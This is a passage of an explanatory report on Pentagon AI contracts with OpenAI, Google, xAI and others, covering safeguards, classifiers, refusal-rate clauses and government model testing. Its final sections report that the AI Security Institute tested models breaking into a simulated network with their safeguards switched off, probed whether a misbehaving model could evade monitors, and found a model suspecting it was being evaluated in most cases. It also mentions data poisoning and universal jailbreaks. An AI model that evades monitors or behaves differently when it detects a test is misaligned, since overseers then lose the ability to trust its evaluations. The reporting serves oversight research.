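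On March 2, OpenAI announced two additions to the agreement, neither of which mentions weapons. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The second records that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

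The reference to commercial data filled a serious gap, because the original text covered only "private information" and didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026, citing Axios). Mulligan had told an X user that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyze such data at scale, but The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that this was wrong, at least by the Pentagon's own interpretation of the law. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved it.

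Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the new language significantly improved the agreement's treatment of surveillance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed that it would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. (Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't a neutral judge of OpenAI.) But he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it. FISA defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that searching purchased records isn't surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so the terms don't cover a single search for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.

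The first of those arguments looks weak because the clause refers to surveillance through commercially acquired information. That reference would be pointless if using such information could never count as surveillance. The point about single searches is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define any of these words.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a similar problem. Intelligence agencies distinguish between targeting someone and collecting other people's information along the way, which they call incidental collection. Suppose analysts use a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and it produces profiles of 3,000 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it had deliberately surveilled only the suspect. Tillipman warns that this qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable side effects.

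OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Altman said serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But neither of the two quoted additions contains this exclusion. Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe the exclusion was in the contract, since it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract could resolve the question.

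Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told an X user that she was not obliged to share contract language. Bullock partly defends OpenAI because he considers it normal for a defense contractor to be unable to publish a whole contract, and Anthropic hadn't published its own. That is a fair excuse for withholding the contract, but OpenAI had asked people to judge the deal by its text and had quoted only the parts it chose. On March 6, four days after the amendments, protesters displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol.

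### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It bases this claim largely on technology. The company says it will provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety stack and keep employees with security clearances involved. It also says it won't supply models without safety training.

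The cloud rule means OpenAI won't install its models on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working connection could take orders from a model in a data center, and a cloud model could choose targets for another program to attack. Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making, although people can shut it down more easily if something goes wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the rule made no difference because its models would have run in the cloud anyway.

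Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI's models are to translate spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms in a Pentagon competition with $100 million in prizes. OpenAI says this fits its usage policies. A person still gives the order, but a mistake by the model could change what the drones do.

The safety stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and can block some of its actions. If an officer asked for a list of Americans who had attended a protest, a classifier could detect the request and block the answer. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers and use them to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

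OpenAI's statement accused other developers of weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. thezvi objected that Anthropic's Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers that could block requests, and engineers on site. But Judge Lin later found that Claude Gov's monitor could only score prompts, not block them, and that Anthropic couldn't see the scores, which partly supports OpenAI. If OpenAI's classifiers work on classified networks as described, the company has a means of enforcement that Anthropic lacked. However, its models weren't yet ready for those networks when it made the claim, according to thezvi, and its contractual limits were weaker than Anthropic's.

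In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of the technology may restrict the Pentagon more than the terms Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to the veto it punished Anthropic for seeking. Whether it did depends on what happens when a classifier blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes," and OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it says it has over its safety stack. Neither has published language that would settle the dispute.

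Hegseth's January memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would object to some of OpenAI's safeguards. He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. At a staff meeting in early March, Altman said he hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them," but he didn't claim a firm right to keep the safeguards. He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If Altman is right, OpenAI's ability to keep its safeguards depends on its lead over other suppliers. The Pentagon has since deliberately used several suppliers.

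### Detecting a breach and responding to it

OpenAI's classifiers would probably be the first to detect a breach, since few of the company's employees can see what happens on a classified network. They would be best at catching openly prohibited requests. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone identifiers and asks which phones were near a certain address on Tuesday. Whether the request breaks the contract depends on whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the Pentagon bought the data and whether a court approved the search. A classifier can't tell any of this from the table. If it blocked every such table, it would also stop analysts from following foreign suspects.

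Cleared employees could get some of this context by asking the analyst. But the Pentagon has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and The Intercept doubts that OpenAI's experts could watch over an organization that large. OpenAI places engineers in military units to help run the system, though the redacted section on system oversight may also give them a right to investigate. Cleared employees who found a breach could not lawfully publish its classified details.

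People in the military might report misuse themselves. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could raise such a problem without Defense Secretary Hegseth "moving them around." Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, so a complaint about one of Hegseth's orders would eventually reach him.

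If OpenAI learned of a breach, it could block similar requests, complain, seek damages or end the contract. Only blocking could stop the conduct immediately, and only if the Pentagon has no right to override it. Under standard government contracts, a supplier usually has to keep performing during a dispute and can claim money later. But the classified deployment comes under OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which is an "other transaction agreement" and so falls outside the usual law on contract disputes. OpenAI's rights in a dispute therefore depend on what it negotiated, and it has published none of those terms.

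OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract." But termination would come after the harm, and it would also withdraw the models from lawful work. It would be legally risky too, because a court might later reject OpenAI's interpretation of a word like "deliberate." Tillipman doubts that a supplier could always leave, even with a strong case. She cites a Washington Post report that officials were ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. OpenAI signed its agreement the day Hegseth showed what could happen to a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms, and a company that remembers this will hesitate to terminate over anything but a flagrant breach.

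### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit also raised doubts about OpenAI's technical safeguards. One document, labeled P00003, is an expanded version of the 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's deliverables in it include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models," which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates." On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate form that records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

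The government's lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company had "never agreed" to such language and that the Pentagon had dropped it from the draft after OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesperson gave a narrower denial, saying the phrase does not appear "in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI," which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it.

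OpenAI's account is plausible. The signed form shows that the two sides agreed on some text for P00003, but not that it was the released text, and an office that handles many drafts can easily release the wrong file. But the lawyer's first answer fits the opposite account, and the Pentagon has an interest in the phrase never having been binding. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading on "Mission Models," but the government blacked out all the text below it, although a definition of a product category seems unlikely to reveal a military secret. Releasing that text and the promised final version of P00003 would resolve the dispute.

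Even if the clause was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon asked for. Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) considers the engineering question more revealing than either denial. The military has ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, and a model that refused every request that mentioned a missile would be useless to an air defense crew.

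Engineers can reduce refusals by training the model on examples of military requests with helpful answers, giving it standing instructions that describe its users and their work, or setting its classifiers to block only the clearest violations. Instructions and classifier settings are fairly easy to reverse. Training changes the model itself and can affect how it answers requests unlike those in the examples. For instance, a model trained to answer bomb disposal teams' questions about explosives may also become more likely to answer other dangerous questions.

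The effect on safety depends on which refusals disappear. Suppose a military model receives 10,000 requests, of which it should refuse 100. At first it correctly refuses 90 but also refuses 500 proper requests, so its refusal rate is 5.9 percent. Better training cuts the mistaken refusals to 50, and the rate falls to 1.4 percent with no loss of protection. Engineers still under pressure to lower the rate could then reach 0.5 percent by making the model comply with all 100 improper requests. They can't tell the useful change from the dangerous one by the rate alone, and "minimal" doesn't specify where they should stop.

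Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used." Her reading goes further than the text, since OpenAI could combine a compliant model with strict external classifiers. OpenAI would then depend entirely on those classifiers, which see less of the context than a person would. Khlaaf also objects to the alternative of letting a private company decide what a military's model will refuse, because she considers such decisions in war a state's responsibility.

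The definition in P00003 does not distinguish mistaken refusals from those that enforce OpenAI's red lines. The Pentagon could have asked for fewer mistaken refusals, measured on requests that both sides had agreed were proper. OpenAI could have met that target and still refused requests that crossed its red lines.

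## The May 2026 agreements with eight companies

On May 1, 2026, two months after signing OpenAI and excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The Pentagon released no contracts, prices or test results. The few terms that have leaked are mostly Google's, and they appear to give the military more freedom than OpenAI's terms do.

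### What the Pentagon announced

The Pentagon said in its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that it would deploy the companies' technology "for lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. These levels indicate how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Level 6 covers data up to secret. Level 7 is less well defined, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems."

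A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing the details of their deals, although the press release gave the impression that the deals were complete. The Pentagon didn't give a start date or say whether it was paying the companies. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had permission to operate on classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

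Getting that permission once took 18 months or more and now takes less than three, according to people in the industry cited by PYMNTS. The Pentagon may have cut paperwork or testing, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell which.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the phrase "lawful operational use" smartly acknowledged public anxiety about military AI. The phrase adds no limits beyond existing law, though it may reassure people. Anthropic had refused a very similar standard.

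### Models, clouds and chips

The eight companies do different jobs. A classified chatbot, for example, requires a model, secured data centers to run it, and chips for those data centers.

| Company | Main contribution | Public wording on lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok models | "All lawful use" |
| OpenAI | GPT models | "All lawful purposes," with some limits on surveillance |
| Google | Gemini models | "Any lawful government purpose" |
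| Nvidia | Open models and chips | Only the Pentagon's general phrase |
| Reflection | Open models, none of them released by May | Only the Pentagon's general phrase |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Only the Pentagon's general phrase |
| AWS | Cloud | Only the Pentagon's general phrase |
| Oracle | Cloud | "Lawful use" |

eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* counts Nvidia, best known for its chips, among the model suppliers and lists Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure. Oracle (2026) describes its role as deploying "advanced AI capabilities" on classified cloud networks. By this count, only five of the eight companies could supply a replacement for Claude, and one of them had not yet released a model.

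### Google's terms

Google signed its agreement on April 27, four days before the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended Google's existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the military's own software send requests to Gemini.

The text of Google's contract is classified, but The Information obtained some of the wording. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose." The contract also states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control." This clause uses "should not" instead of the binding "shall not," and experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*,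 that the language does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

Two other terms weaken Google's position further. Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. It must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, as Tom's Hardware reports. If a filter stopped an analyst from using legally purchased Pentagon data to compile profiles of everyone who attended a protest, Google would have to help loosen it at the government's request. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it could presumably leave such a filter in place.

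Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had welcomed OpenAI's March amendments, told Nolan that Google's deal lacks even the partial guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that the rest may undermine its assurances. Still, it is hard to think of an undisclosed clause that would make Google's promise to adjust its filters harmless.

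A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

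### Why the protest failed this time

Google employees had stopped a military contract before. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025.

On the day Google signed the new deal, more than 600 employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject it. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarizes the letter as arguing that Google can't see how anyone uses its models on isolated networks, so "trust us" would be the only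 guardrail. The letter later gained about a thousand signatures in total. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for their loss of influence. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and after the Maven protests Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Some employees didn't know about the letter. OpenAI and xAI had also already signed by April, so employees could no longer hope that Google's refusal would keep advanced AI off the classified networks.

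Google still turns down some military work. After an internal ethics review, it pulled out of the drone-swarm contest that OpenAI had entered, Tom's Hardware reports. But it is much easier for a company to refuse to build a drone controller than to refuse one use of a general-purpose model that officers already have. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's models are too big and slow to run inside a drone, and was more worried that contracts signed now would set the terms for later, more capable models.

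### xAI and the testing of Grok

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard before OpenAI or Google did. A defense official confirmed its agreement on February 23, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), when Claude was still the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. Neither side has published the text, so nobody outside knows whether xAI asked for any limits.

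More is known about how Grok did in government tests, and most of it is bad. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), citing people familiar with the reviews, reports that the NSA examined several models in November 2024 and found security concerns particular to Grok. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok. Its concerns included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little effort by xAI to find flaws by attacking its own model.

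More recent testing found Grok unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning," in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model depends on. For example, an enemy who expected the military to use Grok could plant hundreds of web pages that describe a missile battery as a radar station. If Grok learned from those pages, it could repeat the error to a military analyst.

The Pentagon's responsible AI team sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, left in February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. A team at GSA separately found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations."

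These findings are limited because the sources are anonymous, the reviews are unpublished, and xAI has released newer versions of Grok since the NSA's review. The testers also ran the model "unguarded", without the filters a military system might add. But nobody has published a later test showing the problems are gone. In the statement the Journal quotes, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and looked forward to deploying Grok, but he didn't respond to the findings. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process.

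US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, perhaps because it complies with hostile requests more often than other models. It is also fast, according to Emil Michael, which would help a crew under attack if its answers were right.

### Reflection's award

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, a New York startup, in 2024. It set out to build open-weight models but had not released one when the Pentagon named it among "the world's leading frontier artificial intelligence companies." TechSpot reported that the company called its deal a "shared understanding," and eWeek suggested that the military might get private test versions of its models.

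The Pentagon has good reason to want open-weight models on a classified network, because once it has a copy, the supplier can't withdraw it and military engineers can adapt it without the supplier's permission. It also has reason to support an American open model, since Chinese companies make most of the popular ones. But neither reason explains why it chose Reflection in May, because Nvidia and OpenAI had already released open models.

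Reflection's backers include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, PYMNTS reports. No public evidence shows that this connection influenced the award. The Pentagon could have addressed the suspicion of favoritism by publishing its selection criteria, but its announcement didn't include them.

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5, five months after the award, and released its weights on October 16, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about as well in the company's own tests as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from July. GLM-5.2's successor had come out in August. Beam is a respectable first model, but the Pentagon named Reflection a frontier company before outsiders could check whether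 it was one.

Investors had also put a high price on the company before it had a product. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, gave its valuation as $25 billion in April, Forlini writes, although TechSpot reported in May that the company was still seeking money at that valuation. The figure predates the Pentagon's announcement, so the award can't have produced it unless investors already expected government business. The award may have helped afterwards. Three weeks later, the Department of Energy agreed to use Reflection's models in its research and to let the company use government computing, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

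### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

In its May announcement, the Pentagon cited GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday office use, as evidence that its AI program was working. It said more than 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, "cutting many tasks from months to days." GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified data, so these figures don't measure how the models perform on classified networks.

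The platform opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its only model. It reached 1.5 million users in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's addition in February (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but months of security testing followed, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

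These are the platform's first versions tuned for the military, although the tuning sounds modest in ChatGPT's case. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" but also as a "familiar commercial experience." Office workers elsewhere already have the features it listed, such as chat, files and custom GPTs. ChatGPT Mil is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

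In September, officials reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The weekly figure is much stronger evidence of regular use than the May figure, which counted everyone who had ever tried the platform. The Pentagon also said in May that users had sent "tens of millions" of prompts. If that meant 50 million, the average user had sent about 38 in up to five months, or roughly two a week.

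Some people use the platform because they have to. One official told Vincent that staff who bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office." The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but such requirements raise the number of users whether or not the tool helps.

User numbers also don't measure accuracy or safety. Suppose 2 million people each send five prompts a week, and 1 percent of the 10 million answers contain a serious mistake. If users catch 90 percent of those 100,000 mistakes, 10,000 get through. If users come to trust the model and catch only half, 50,000 get through, but the number of users stays the same, or might even rise because checking less saves time. Kahn warned of this tendency to rely too much on a machine, known as automation bias, and said the Pentagon's next step should be to train people against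 it.

The Pentagon could measure the models' accuracy by having specialists check a random sample of answers and record which mistakes users had missed, and by comparing Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the same tasks. It may be doing both, but it has not published any results. According to Hale, officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, and a wrong figure in one of those could mislead the lawmakers who oversee the program.

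### Whether eight suppliers prevent dependence

The Pentagon says that using many suppliers "prevents AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on a product that is too hard to replace. Moving its classified work off Claude took more than six months, in part because no other model was in place when the dispute began. If several approved models already run on the same network, an officer can switch much sooner. Kahn adds that people who can compare models' answers learn that each makes different mistakes.

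But approved models still aren't interchangeable, because each unit has to adapt its instructions when it switches models. The Pentagon can also be slow to use the options it has. GenAI.mil, for example, relied on Gemini alone for nearly nine months.

The suppliers also depend on one another. Nvidia sells chips to the other suppliers and has invested in Reflection. In June, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing at one of its data centers, Forlini reports, so two of the five model makers rely on Elon Musk's company. If Musk fell out with the president again, as he did in 2025, the Pentagon could lose access to new versions of Grok while Reflection lost the computing it needs to train its next model. The Pentagon could keep running Beam, because its weights are public. Adding models also doesn't reduce other kinds of dependence, such as that of Maven's users, who still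 work in Palantir's software after switching models.

### What more suppliers do to a company's limits

The Pentagon's ability to replace a supplier also weakens that supplier's bargaining position. When Claude was the only model on classified networks, losing it would have disrupted the military's work for months, so the Pentagon had some reason to compromise. With five model makers, the Pentagon would lose only the advantage of one company's model over the next best. A company that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes can't expect it to concede more than that advantage is worth.

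The talks in early 2026 fit this pattern. In mid-February an official admitted that replacing Claude would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official also said that one rival had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. OpenAI signed later that month with several stated limits and kept control over its safeguards. Google signed in April and agreed to adjust its safeguards on request.

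Competition may not be the main cause, because Google had also watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. Nolan notes that Google can point to legal and business risks in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Fear of punishment could have produced the same contract even if there had been only two suppliers. But officials do seem to have understood that extra suppliers could give them leverage. In a July letter, Warren (2026) quotes a New York Times report that they hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

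Suppliers could keep their limits if they all insisted on the same ones. In February, employees at Google and OpenAI petitioned their companies to adopt Anthropic's restrictions, but xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. A united front would therefore have required xAI to go back on its deal, and each company that held out would have left more work for those that signed.

A company with a model nobody else can match is in a stronger position. That may be why the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos even while the Pentagon was excluding the company. This advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up, and it protects only the limits that the leading company cares about.

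Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier, so no company would lose business by insisting on them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. In late April, days before the Pentagon announced the eight agreements, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such safeguards.

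## Agreements that let governments test the models they use

The Pentagon has not published how well the models on its classified networks perform, but other government bodies examine frontier models as their main job and sometimes publish their findings. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers voluntarily give both access, often to unreleased models, so they can test for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

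These bodies come closer to the independent assessment that Heidy Khlaaf asked for than anything visible in the Pentagon's agreements. But they need the developers' consent, and they belong to governments that buy from the same companies and want them to succeed.

### What the American agreements provide

The center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was apparently still in force then, two months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

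The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described the access in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government evaluators can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

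Developers also "frequently" supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers can't get. These versions matter to testers because when a model refuses to write attack code, the evaluator learns that the refusal works but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks," which get around even the strongest defenses.

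The announcement is much vaguer about what happens to the results. It mentions sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities, but it doesn't specify who may publish a finding or whether the developer can object first. The center can write more freely about open-weight models, since it can download them without permission. For example, it has published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

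The announcement sets no penalty for a developer that withdraws. The government could still buy access to the finished product and test it, but it would lose early access and the version without safeguards. Politics, rather than the agreement, might discourage a company that sells to federal agencies from withdrawing, since doing so could offend them.

The government began procuring AI models before these agreements were in place. xAI's agreement came four days after the Pentagon announced SpaceX as a supplier for classified networks, and about seven months after GSA began offering Grok to every federal agency.

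### The British government's three roles

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tests, buys and promotes the same companies' models. It includes the AI Security Institute. On February 13, 2025, the head of DSIT, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) states the two sides' "shared intention" to work together on the biggest opportunities from advanced AI. Anthropic described the plan as exploring how Claude could help people find and use government services online, establishing good practice for using AI in the public sector, and supporting economic development. The memorandum expresses hopes and, like most such memoranda, contains little that a court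 could enforce.

Anthropic can still learn what a government needs before the government buys anything, and the department may have a better chance of attracting investment. The UK government published a second memorandum, with OpenAI, in July 2025 (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, 2025). The Australian Government (2026) has since published its own with Anthropic, which also combines economic opportunity with "keeping Australians safe."

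The Anthropic memorandum did lead to a public service. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and the company describes the project as building on the memorandum. The assistant is meant to guide people through government services and give them tailored advice, starting with helping jobseekers find work, training or financial support.

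Anthropic says it was "selected" for the work, which could mean that it won an open competition or that officials simply picked it. If other companies had a fair chance to bid, the memorandum gave Anthropic at most a head start in understanding what the department wanted. If they didn't, the nonbinding memorandum helped Anthropic get the work without the competition that is supposed to protect taxpayers.

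By February 2024, before either memorandum, the AI Security Institute had begun testing unreleased models. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, the same day the Americans announced theirs. Its researchers have also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, to see whether a misbehaving model could evade them.

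All this testing depends on the companies' cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers." The institute wants to help the industry write technical standards instead. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose useful criticism and some goodwill, but the institute could not make it hand over its next model.

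### The Zero Energy tests

On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's two newest top models, working without human help, had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built.

Testers call such a network a cyber range. It has computers, accounts and security controls like a real company's, but an attacker can take it over without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute had first reported a model completing an easier range, called The Last Ones, only in April. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

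The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in, so a model that beat it had solved a problem designed to be solvable. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. To get in, a model would have to find a weakness that professionals had missed.

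| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

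Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The test conditions also favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. In a real company, defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who needed that long. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't fully explain Astra's success, because Sol failed every time.

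The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states in the abstract. ChatGPT should refuse if a member of the public asks it to break into a company, but anyone who got hold of a version without these safeguards could attack 100 similar networks for about $16,800. If real defenders stopped 95 of those attacks, each successful break-in would still cost only about $3,400.

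The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is much closer to the second criterion because it is a single simulated network.

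### Models that suspect a test

A day later the institute published a more worrying result for anyone who relies on testing. Governments and companies increasingly supervise AI agents with monitors, often other AI models, that read what an agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, and can stop it before it does harm. While testing frontier models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May.

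One difficulty is that a model may realize it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief.

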